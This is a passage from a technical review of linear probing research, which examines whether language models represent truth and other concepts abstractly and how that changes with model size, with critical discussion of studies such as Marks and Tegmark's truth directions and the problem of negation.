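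Another option is to project the activations of every model to the same number of dimensions. This gives all the probes the same number of weights, but the projection can introduce other differences. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which activations vary most, so it may discard a concept that causes little of the variation. A random projection from d to k dimensions shrinks the distance between class averages to about √(k/d) of its original length. If the scatter around those averages is equal in all directions, the projection doesn't change the amount of scatter along each remaining direction. Projecting to 1,000 dimensions would then leave 49% of the separation at a width of 4,096 but only 35% at 8,192, which puts the wider model at a disadvantage. If the activations vary mainly along about a hundred directions, the scatter shrinks along with the distance and the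 problem largely disappears.

Equalizing dimensions also can't remove features that the wider model computed. A thousand random mixtures of the model's 8,192 activations still contain traces of all of them, including any additional surface features. The control gives the probes the same number of inputs, but it doesn't address the concern about random features in the models.

Probing a model with random weights addresses that concern more directly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and took activations from layer 12, the same layer they used in the trained model. They trained probes on 70% of a set of statements about which class an animal belongs to and tested them on the other 30%.

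| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The two versions have the same width, depth and architecture, and the probes used the same statements. Pretraining must therefore have contributed to the perfect scores, because neither the number of dimensions nor the random features of an untrained network can account for them.

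The result depends on the concept. Voita and Titov note that for linguistic properties, probes are often barely more accurate on trained models than on randomly initialized ones. Even a randomly initialized network preserves information about which word it received, and that is often enough to guess the word's part of speech. Knowing which words are in a sentence about an animal helps much less in determining whether the sentence is true.

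Bao and colleagues ran this test on one model, one layer and one dataset. The result shows that training matters at one size, but not why scores rise between sizes. A wider trained model may have learned more surface cues as well as a better representation of truth. Their comparison of several models on negated statements bears more directly on abstraction, because the probes had to transfer.

### Reading the format instead of the reasoning

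A probe can score perfectly on held-out data and pass a shuffled-label test without measuring the intended concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B, which has a width of 5,120, for three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: logic problems for deduction, science questions for induction, and, for abduction, a task that asks which hypothesis best explains two observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. None of 5,000 label shuffles produced an accuracy close to that (p < 0.0002).

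But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout. The abduction tasks had two answer options and the others had four, so a probe could get the same perfect score by recognizing the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues used linear regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

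This drop is weaker evidence of a confound than it appears, because the benchmark labels and the reasoning labels divide the examples identically. Removing the benchmark information would therefore also remove any real representation of reasoning. The stronger evidence is the design itself, along with the finding that separation remained nearly perfect between the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options can't be the only cue.

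Two further tests found little sign of distinct reasoning modes. When Sahoo and colleagues matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three kinds, the match agreed with the benchmark's intended kind 42.5% of the time. Steering from one kind toward another restored accuracy in 40.0% of cases, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well. With only 20 random directions, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The study therefore leaves open whether the model has separate reasoning modes. A better test would use several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning and evaluate on benchmarks left out of training, which amounts to measuring CCGP.

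### Decoding and abstraction across eleven models

Zeng and Wang's reversal experiment lets us compare how decoding, CCGP and parallelism change with model size. They tested 11 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and each model completed 30 sessions of up to 320 trials. The models had to answer "left" or "right" to each made-up word, and the correct answers reversed every 15 to 32 trials.

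As in the monkey experiment, the rule set, the response and the reward ($25 or $5 for a correct answer) define eight conditions. Zeng and Wang recorded activations just before each word appeared and just before the model answered. To estimate chance levels of parallelism and CCGP, they shuffled the order of the entries in the activation vectors separately for each condition. This keeps the scatter within a condition but destroys any direction that conditions share.

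The table gives the rank correlation ρ (which can range from −1 to 1) between parameter count and each measure for the rule set.

| Measure for the rule set | Just before the answer | Before the word appears |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | significant increase | ρ = 0.35, P = 0.30 |
| CCGP | ρ = 0.49, P = 0.12 | ρ = 0.35, P = 0.30 |
| Parallelism | ρ = 0.40, P = 0.23 | ρ = 0.66, P = 0.03 |

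Just before the answer, the results match the dimensionality explanation: decoding improved clearly with size, while the two measures of abstraction showed only positive trends. Before the word appeared, however, parallelism increased significantly and decoding did not. One reason may be that decoding and CCGP were already around 0.9 at that point, even in sessions without successful inference, while parallelism was about 0.6 in those sessions and had more room to rise.

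Neither pattern is well established. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.84, so the nonsignificant trends could reflect a substantial increase in abstraction or none. The one significant result for parallelism is among six comparisons in the table, and six independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 by chance about 26% of the time.

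The model's response behaved differently from the rule set. In larger models the response was easier to decode, but its directions were less consistent across conditions. The same happens in the bent square when its combination part grows. A larger model may encode "left" partly according to the particular word and rule set that led to it. Whatever the cause, decoding improved while abstraction fell for this variable, so decoding accuracy can't be used as a measure of abstraction.

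The comparison also doesn't isolate width, because Zeng and Wang's main analysis joined the activations from nearly all layers into one vector. That vector has roughly 130,000 entries for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 650,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. They sometimes reduced these vectors to the components that explained 95% of the variation, but the number of components could still differ between models.

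Larger models also made inferences from a single error more often, and sessions with such inference had higher scores for the rule set, measured just before the answer: 0.86 against 0.73 for decoding, 0.67 against 0.58 for CCGP and 0.55 against 0.47 for parallelism. Averaging over all of a model's sessions could therefore produce an upward trend with size on every measure merely because larger models had more of these sessions. Comparing model sizes separately within sessions with and without such inference would show whether any trend remains.

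The word-vector experiment by Mikolov and colleagues came closer to isolating width, and wider vectors solved more analogies. Solving an analogy requires roughly parallel differences between word vectors, so this is closer to a test of abstraction than of decoding. But the extra dimensions may have helped directly, because unrelated vectors are less likely to point in similar directions by chance, which leaves fewer wrong words near the right answer. For language models, training several widths on the same data and measuring parallelism in both the trained models and untrained copies would show how much of any increase in parallelism requires learning.

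## Why training might make concepts more linear and abstract

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't directly reward parallel concept directions. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers still don't fully understand why this training produces representations that are useful for many other purposes. Several partial explanations differ on which kind of scale should matter: training time, data, depth, width or capability.

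### Next-token prediction and gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes text using a list of yes-or-no concepts. Each token stands for one full combination of values, while a context fixes some values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". As in Park and colleagues' definition, each context has a vector f, each token has a vector g, and the next-token probabilities depend on the dot products f·g.

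Parallel directions can arise from matching odds. Suppose that whenever a context leaves gender open, the odds of female to male are the same for every pair of words. Then for every such context,

f·[g(queen) − g(king)] = f·[g(woman) − g(man)] = log(odds).

If two vectors have the same dot product with every f, they can't differ along any direction these contexts span, so the two gender differences are identical within that space. The assumption holds if concepts are independent of each other, but it often fails in real text, since the odds of "actress" to "actor" needn't match those of "queen" to "king".

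The other explanation doesn't need equal odds. When a context makes clear that the person is female, "king" should have a probability close to zero. That requires a very large value of f·[g(queen) − g(king)], so training keeps lengthening the difference vector g(queen) − g(king). Contexts that fix only gender push the difference vectors of all gender pairs in the same direction. Suppose two of these vectors start with length 1 and at right angles to each other, and training adds to both the same vector of length D, which is at right angles to the original two. Their cosine is then D²/(1 + D²), which is 0.5 when D is 1, 0.9 when D is 3 and 0.99 when D is 10.

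Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine approaches 1 for a simplified loss that includes only contexts of this kind. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies among them, average cosines were at least 0.97 for both tokens and contexts. The results were weaker when many combinations of concepts had no token, as in real language. With 12 concepts, the average was 0.90 for tokens but only 0.55 for contexts, possibly because the networks needed more training. The figure for contexts matters more here because probes read context vectors.

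The theory also predicts that a concept has the same direction in contexts as in tokens. Jiang and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2-7B with pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. The difference between two contexts had an average cosine of 0.042 with the difference between the matching words, and 0.011 with the difference between non-matching words. This fits the prediction, but the alignment is very weak.

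If this mechanism is important, directions should become more parallel as training continues and the model learns to rule out more words. Width should matter little, because reducing the number of dimensions in the simulations lowered the cosines only slightly. The theory can't predict the effect of depth, because it assumes that each context's vector can be adjusted freely rather than being computed by a stack of layers.

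### Truth as a clue to later text

Gender helps a model choose between two next words, but the truth of an earlier sentence is useful only if it helps predict what follows. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it does, because true statements tend to occur near each other, as do false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

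Their evidence from real text is modest. Annotators labelled 2.1% of event mentions in a collection of news articles as certainly false. Two mentions in the same article were both labelled false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But these labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, so the result may reflect how negations cluster more than how false claims do.

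The main contribution is a small model in which a truth direction forms. Each training sequence has a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British. In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A network that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is processing can predict the last attribute better. With many possible attributes, the saving is

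H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

or 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99.

In the simplest version, a single layer adds a contribution from the subject to one from the attribute. The subject contributes the vector for its correct attribute minus its own vector, and the attribute contributes the vector for its correct subject minus its own. The contributions cancel for France and Paris, but for France and Rome they sum to Paris − France + Italy − Rome, which has length 2 if each of the four vectors has length 1 and all are at right angles to each other.

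A linear probe can't use this difference in length directly, since the remainder points in a new direction for every false pair. But the layer then rescales its output to a fixed length, say 1. Suppose the output also has a constant part that starts with length 1, at right angles to the rest. After rescaling, the constant part is still 1 for a true pair but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false one, so a linear probe along it can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without rescaling, no linear probe could separate true from false in this model. Rescaling also makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true pair.

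They also trained one-layer networks with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. The networks memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, but a linear truth direction abruptly appeared only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the networks learned to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false pair. The direction appeared later when false sequences were rarer, and it never appeared when there were none.

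Small transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two phases when trained on factual sentences, which helps explain why true and false statements become linearly separable. But each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so these experiments don't test whether one direction could separate true from false statements across several topics. The mechanism would allow this, because the length of the remainder doesn't depend on which fact is wrong.

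In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that Llama computes truth by cancellation.

On this account, a model can distinguish a false statement from a true one only if it has memorized the relevant fact. Truth should therefore be readable for more statements in larger models trained on more text, though it could remain unreadable for rare facts even in a very large model. The model does not need to be very wide or deep, since the truth direction forms in a single layer.

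### Inputs, targets and depth

Jiang and colleagues prove that the directions end up perfectly parallel, which seldom happens in real networks. Yang and colleagues calculate how parallel the directions become in linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by weights.

Their networks learn about objects that vary in shape and color. As in the bent square earlier, the class averages have a part for each concept and a part for the combination of the two. Let ν be the strength of the combination part divided by that of the shape part, both measured as variances. This corresponds to h² in the earlier example, so parallelism is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). If the ratio is ν_x in the inputs and ν_y in the targets (the outputs the network should learn to produce), a network with L hidden layers ends up with

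ν_L = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1))

in its last hidden layer. With one hidden layer, inputs and targets have equal influence. With more layers, the targets dominate.

Suppose parallelism is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets. Then ν_x is 0.8/1.2, or 2/3, and ν_y is 0.2/1.8, or 1/9. With one hidden layer, ν is √(2/27), or 0.27, which gives a parallelism of 0.57. With nine hidden layers, ν is (2/3)^0.1 · (1/9)^0.9, or 0.13, which gives a parallelism of 0.77. The table also shows the opposite case, where the inputs are more abstract than the targets.

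| Hidden layers | Inputs 0.2, targets 0.8 | Inputs 0.8, targets 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Depth increases abstraction only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and most of the gain comes from the first few layers. LLaMA-2 has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. If the law applied to these models with the values in the middle column, the extra 48 layers would increase abstraction by less than 0.01.

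It is unclear which column is closer to language modelling. If a network learns separate labels for shape and color, ν_y is zero and the law predicts perfect parallelism. In next-token prediction, however, each target is sampled from many possible continuations. Yang and colleagues point out that ν_y may then be large, but they don't estimate it for language.

The law doesn't include width, so widening a network without changing its inputs, targets or depth should leave the final parallelism the same. The exact solutions also rely on strong assumptions besides linearity, such as output weights that adjust instantly. But when Yang and colleagues trained small nonlinear image networks with two to eight blocks of layers, parallelism still rose with depth.

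The law describes the end of training. When the initial weights are small, parallelism can rise almost to 1 during training and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. More training therefore won't always increase abstraction, and a difference between two models may reflect how far each has got in training.

Nonlinear functions weaken abstraction. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common types in an infinitely wide layer, the function never moves parallelism further from zero. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B by replacing the nonlinear function in the final block with a linear one and remeasuring the translation directions for their 18 language pairs. The average cosine between the differences of individual word pairs rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and it increased for every language pair. Average probe accuracy on held-out words rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, falling only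 for French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

An increase in all 18 cases is good evidence that this nonlinearity weakens abstraction, even though the proof doesn't cover the type Gemma uses. But the experiment changed only one block of one model, so it doesn't test the depth law or any effect of model size. Larger models also have nonlinear functions in every block, so the result gives no reason to expect them to represent concepts more abstractly.

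### Tighter classes in larger models

Width does affect how tightly activations cluster. When a network is trained to classify until it makes no errors, the last-layer activations of each class tend to shrink to a single point, and the points end up equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class per token, so Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for the same pattern in 230 small language models. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, widths from 64 to 1,024 and up to 12 layers, and were all trained on simple children's stories.

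In larger models, activations that preceded the same next token (a class) were closer together relative to the distances between classes. Width contributed more to this than depth. The class averages were also more evenly spread out. Models with tighter classes predicted new text better, and this correlation was weak but still present (R² = 0.19) among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data.

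These classes are tokens, not concepts such as truth. If the classes of a concept tightened in the same way, the transfer-error formula implies that transfer could improve without any gain in parallelism. Complete collapse would destroy abstraction, because four classes at equal distances form the tetrahedron described earlier, in which parallelism is zero.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied networks trained on toy languages. In one language, a phrase such as "dark red small circle" always leads to the label for a red circle. Nothing in the eight labels indicates that red circles and red squares have anything in common. The networks still arranged their activations by shared color and shape at first. Later in training, this structure weakened and the classes moved toward equal spacing, especially in larger networks.

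Zhao and colleagues argue that real training data resembles this setup, since a long passage rarely occurs twice with different continuations. However, their networks were trained on the same 800 examples up to 10,000 times, whereas language models are usually trained on a text only a few times. Language models' vocabularies are also much larger than the models' width, so the tokens can't all be equally spaced. And in the toy networks, structure based on meaning could survive in earlier layers. The experiment is a reason not to assume that more capacity and training always increase abstraction, but it doesn't show that today's large models are losing it.

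### High dimensionality as part of abstraction

High dimensionality has so far mostly been a rival explanation for good probe scores, but it may also be part of what models learn. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations near a given point. It estimated this from distances between neighbors, which grow more slowly in higher dimensions as more neighbors are included. Including twice as many neighbors requires doubling the radius on a line, but increasing it by only about 7% in ten dimensions. A curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1 however many directions it bends through, but its effective dimensionality can be higher.

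The five models in the study had 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, but the intrinsic dimension of their representations was only in the tens. It peaked in the middle layers, roughly layers 7 to 20 of 32 in most of the models. Width alone doesn't produce this peak, since it was absent before training and much lower when the words in the text were shuffled.

Around the peak, probes became worse at recovering surface features such as sentence length. Probes for grammatical order and plausible meaning, and linear probes for sentiment and toxicity, reached or came close to their best accuracy. In the Pythia family, the peak was higher in larger models, but it didn't grow in proportion to their widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120.

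Cheng and colleagues use "abstract" for information about grammar and meaning as opposed to wording. They found that activations can occupy more dimensions in the same layers where this information becomes easiest to read. Forcing the activations of a small and a large model into the same number of dimensions could therefore remove some of what the larger one has learned. They didn't measure whether concept directions were parallel, and their results don't establish linearity because their probes for grammar and meaning were small neural networks.

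### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that some summaries of the world are so useful that most capable learners will arrive at them. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on other things. If truth or sentiment is a summary of this kind, a capable model should use the same variable for it in many contexts, and more capable models should represent it more abstractly.

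*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one learner's concept must be a function of another's. For example, once the bias of a coin is known, one half of a long series of flips gives no further information about the other half, and either half is enough to work out the bias. Suppose another learner makes the same predictions with a different variable, M, which also makes the halves independent. For any fixed value of M, the bias calculated from one half must always match the bias calculated from the other. Because the halves are independent given M, this is possible only if the bias is constant for that value of M, so M must determine the bias. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem. The paper also cites evidence that different neural networks converge on similar representations.

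The theorem applies only to concepts that meet its conditions, and many human concepts may not. For example, a reader often can't tell from either half of the surrounding text whether a statement is true. The theorem also allows any function from one learner's variables to the other's, including nonlinear ones, so two models could share a concept that only one of them represents linearly. Explaining linear directions would therefore still require an argument like that of Jiang and colleagues.

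Another objection is that a good summary for one purpose can be a bad one for another. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues that the quality of an abstraction depends entirely on the questions one wants to answer with it. A frictionless plane is useful for predicting how a ball rolls, but not how much heat it generates. Language models learn to predict the next token, and for that purpose "people often write this" may be more useful than "this is true". The toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues can't distinguish the two, because the true attribute is always the most frequent one. In real text, people often write common misconceptions even though they are false.

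Greater capability could also lead models to use shared directions less. A small model has to rely on broad summaries because it can't store many details, while a larger one has room for finer distinctions that split a human concept into several. That would fit Zeng and Wang's finding that larger models encoded their own response less consistently across conditions, although their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

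## Truth and falsehood in small and large models

These theories disagree about whether larger models should represent truth more abstractly, so only experiments can settle the question. The best-known evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Marks and Tegmark wrote several sets of simple statements, using a fixed template for each set so that little varied within it apart from truth. One set places cities in countries ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine"), another translates Spanish words, and two compare numbers, one using "larger" ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and the other "smaller". The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, so each set has 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. Other sets insert "not" into the city and translation statements or join two city statements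 with "and" or "or". As a harder test, they used about 37,600 statements from earlier work, some of them ambiguous or disputed.

A truth probe might be detecting how probable the text is. Negated statements help rule this out, because "France" is a very likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. For negated statements about cities, truth correlated at −0.63 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement, compared with 0.85 for the statements without negation. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative.

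### Number comparisons at three sizes

Marks and Tegmark plotted the models' activations from the full stop at the end of each statement along the two directions of greatest variation. They put the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in one plot. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated within each set, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along a common direction in both sets.

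Marks and Tegmark explain such patterns with two features. One is truth, and the other correlates with truth in one set of statements and anticorrelates with it in the other. For number comparisons, the second feature could be whether the first number is larger. If it is, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false. This is the bent square from earlier, with wording in place of topic and h as the strength of the second feature relative to truth. A model's directions for the two sets can therefore go from opposite (h well above 1) to shared (h well below 1) if truth becomes stronger relative to the second feature.

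The plots are weaker evidence about the 7B model than they seem, because they show only the two strongest directions and the model could represent truth along a weaker one. Marks later wrote that each of the two datasets looked similar in the 7B and 13B models when plotted separately, and that only the combined 7B plot split into clusters based on surface features.

The pattern also depends on the layer. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for the negated statements. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. If two models differ when each is measured at only one layer, it could therefore be because one of them reaches the same arrangement at a later layer.

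### Transfer between topics and between opposites

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both kinds of number comparison and tested them on Spanish translations. In the 13B and 70B models, these probes were more than 95% accurate with every probing method. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this result is the study's best evidence for an abstract representation of truth. Averaged over all test sets, probes also transferred better in these two models than in the 7B model.

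*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared some of the published accuracies with those of a classifier given only the words and letter sequences of each statement. The table shows the results for mass-mean probes, which use the difference in means.

| Training data → test data | 13B | 70B | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons → translations | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Cities and negated cities → negated translations | 96% | 99% | 50% |
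| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 7% | 55% | 0% |
| Cities → negated cities | 75% | 37% | 35% |

Wording can't explain the results in the first two rows, but those results hardly changed between the 13B and 70B models. The results in the last two rows, where the training data contain only one of two opposites, changed in different directions.

A classifier that used only the wording got 99% of "larger than" statements right, because those with a high first number are usually true, but it got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B probe scored only 7% on the latter, which fits the idea that it mainly detected which number was larger. In the 70B model, transfer accuracy rose only to 55%, so a probe trained on one set was still nearly useless on the other. This result is consistent with the common direction in the plot. If truth and the flipping feature are about equally strong, the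 two sets share a direction that a probe can find only when it is trained on both. Alternatively, other features may scatter the activations so widely along the mass-mean direction that the probe fails even though the truth directions are similar.

The larger model did worse on cities. The layer may be partly responsible, but the step from 13B to 70B didn't make truth more abstract on every test. Marks and Tegmark also couldn't explain why mass-mean probes trained on cities and negated cities together did poorly overall in the 70B model.

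A forum re-test of published truth probes measured transfer more broadly, but at a single model size. It trained roughly 1,500 probes, using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of LLaMA-2-13B-chat. It compared each probe's accuracy on other datasets with the accuracy of probes trained on those datasets. Among probes from about a third of the way through the network onward, 36% recovered more than 80% of this accuracy, and the best one recovered 93% on average. Probes from the first nine layers did poorly.

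The re-test left open whether smaller models would do as well, and Marks replied with the LLaMA-2 comparison. He also cited the negated statements as evidence that the probes detect more than how probable the text is. The re-test's author answered that this evidence doesn't distinguish truth from what people believe, and Marks agreed. No result in this section distinguishes the two, because informed people would label the statements correctly.

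### Shifting false statements toward true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. They gave a model two labelled translations followed by an unlabelled one, for which it had to output TRUE or FALSE. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements, they added the probe's direction to the activations and computed

effect = (D after the shift − D before the shift) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

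An effect of 0 means nothing changed, while 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. For true statements, the direction was subtracted. The table gives the effect of the false-to-true shift first, then the true-to-false shift.

| Training data | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
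| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Both number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

With the cities data, logistic-regression directions had a much larger effect in the 70B model, but mass-mean directions did not. The length of the shifts may explain part of this. Marks and Tegmark chose each length so that the probe would score the average false statement, once shifted, the same as the average true one. If c is the cosine between the logistic direction and the difference in means, this shift covers only c² of the distance between the averages. That is one half in the toy example with the second feature, and 16% with a cosine of 0.4. Logistic directions could therefore have become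 more effective in the 70B model merely because they were closer to the difference in means, even if the model relied on truth no more than the 13B model did.

The mass-mean results don't have this problem, but they are mixed. The effect rose with size for number comparisons, but for cities it fell in one direction and stayed the same in the other. Two models are too few to tell whether either change is a trend.

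The test is also not specific to truth. Mass-mean directions from likely and unlikely text with no factual statements moved the 13B model's answers more than directions from both number comparisons did. Since true translations are also the probable ones, a shift toward probable text could make the model output TRUE. The 70B model also handled translations differently. When Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between true and false prompts, the activation at the full stop affected the 70B model's answer for cities but not for translations. A shift at the full stop may therefore act through different later steps in the two models.

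### The negation problem

Levinstein and Herrmann had argued earlier in 2023, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that truth probes don't detect truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's published probe, a small neural network, and applied it to LLaMA-30B, an earlier model with 33 billion parameters. On topics left out of its training, the probe classified 69–97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. But its accuracy was only 37–41% on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and 43–56% on negated statements about companies.

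Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy rose to only 53–63%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that leaves room for a general truth direction. They model the activation of a statement as

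a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic and sentence form, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G represents truth in both forms, while t_P flips with negation. Going from false to true therefore changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones.

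A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the probe separates true from false negated statements in proportion to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so it labels true negated statements as false, and false ones as true, whenever t_P is longer than t_G. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G. The ratio ‖t_P‖/‖t_G‖ is the same quantity as h in the number comparisons.

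For cities, t_P might represent how closely the city and the country are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. Ravfogel and colleagues found a mechanism by which truth directions form. It detects whether a subject and an attribute match, so on its own it would produce a feature like this, whose relation to truth flips under negation.

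Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Llama-3-8B, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B. A classifier that used both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. It was 95% accurate on falsehoods that a model produced in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

This counters the claim that linear probes can't find anything general, but t_G may still be a mixture of narrower features that happen to agree on the tested statements. The model also represents "false" as the exact opposite of "true". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the two directions were not exact opposites across 16 language models, so more than one axis may be needed even without negation.

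### Capability or parameter count

Bao and colleagues, whose test with random weights showed that pretraining produces the truth signal, argue that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the language model, not the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes transferred.

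| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so neither depth nor width explains why probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but transferred on four in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B does much better than Llama-2-7B on standard benchmarks, and so does Mistral-7B, where probes also transferred on four topics. Capability therefore predicts the results better than parameter count does. But the newer models also differ from Llama-2-7B in their training data, and there are too few models here to tell which difference matters.

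Bao and colleagues counted a topic as a success if its AUROC was above 0.5, a low bar that requires only that the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements point slightly the same way. Because a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would turn a failure into a success, the steps from four to five to six successful topics might reflect small changes in AUROC.

The choice of layer is a bigger concern. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, such probes transferred well.

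Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger's directions explained. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 both were near 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the flipping one. If the two directions are at right angles, these figures imply a parallelism of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

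Bao and colleagues probed this model at layers 12 and 13, in the middle of the transition. They chose the layers where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their scatter, but that separation is little evidence of whether the directions agree. A few layers later, the probes might have transferred on all six topics. The choice of layer was even less certain in Llama-2-7B, where the same criterion showed a clear peak only for Spanish translations. The trend with capability could partly reflect how early in the network each model combines a fact with a negation.

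That would still be a difference between the models, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that one has an abstract representation of truth and the other lacks one. Poulis and colleagues found consistently strong transfer among simple, negated and joined city statements in all four of their models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are both less than half the size of Llama-2-7B. These tests covered only cities, so they don't show that small models would succeed on all of Bao and colleagues' topics.

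### Newer model families

A 1.5-billion-parameter model can have both of Bürger's directions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts left out of training. The truth direction for affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on those statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction, computed from both forms, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If those two directions have the same length, the part that flips sign under negation is about 1.6 times as long as the general part.

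A general truth direction therefore doesn't require a large model. Its strength relative to the flipping direction may change with capability, which would affect whether a probe trained on one kind of statement finds the general one.

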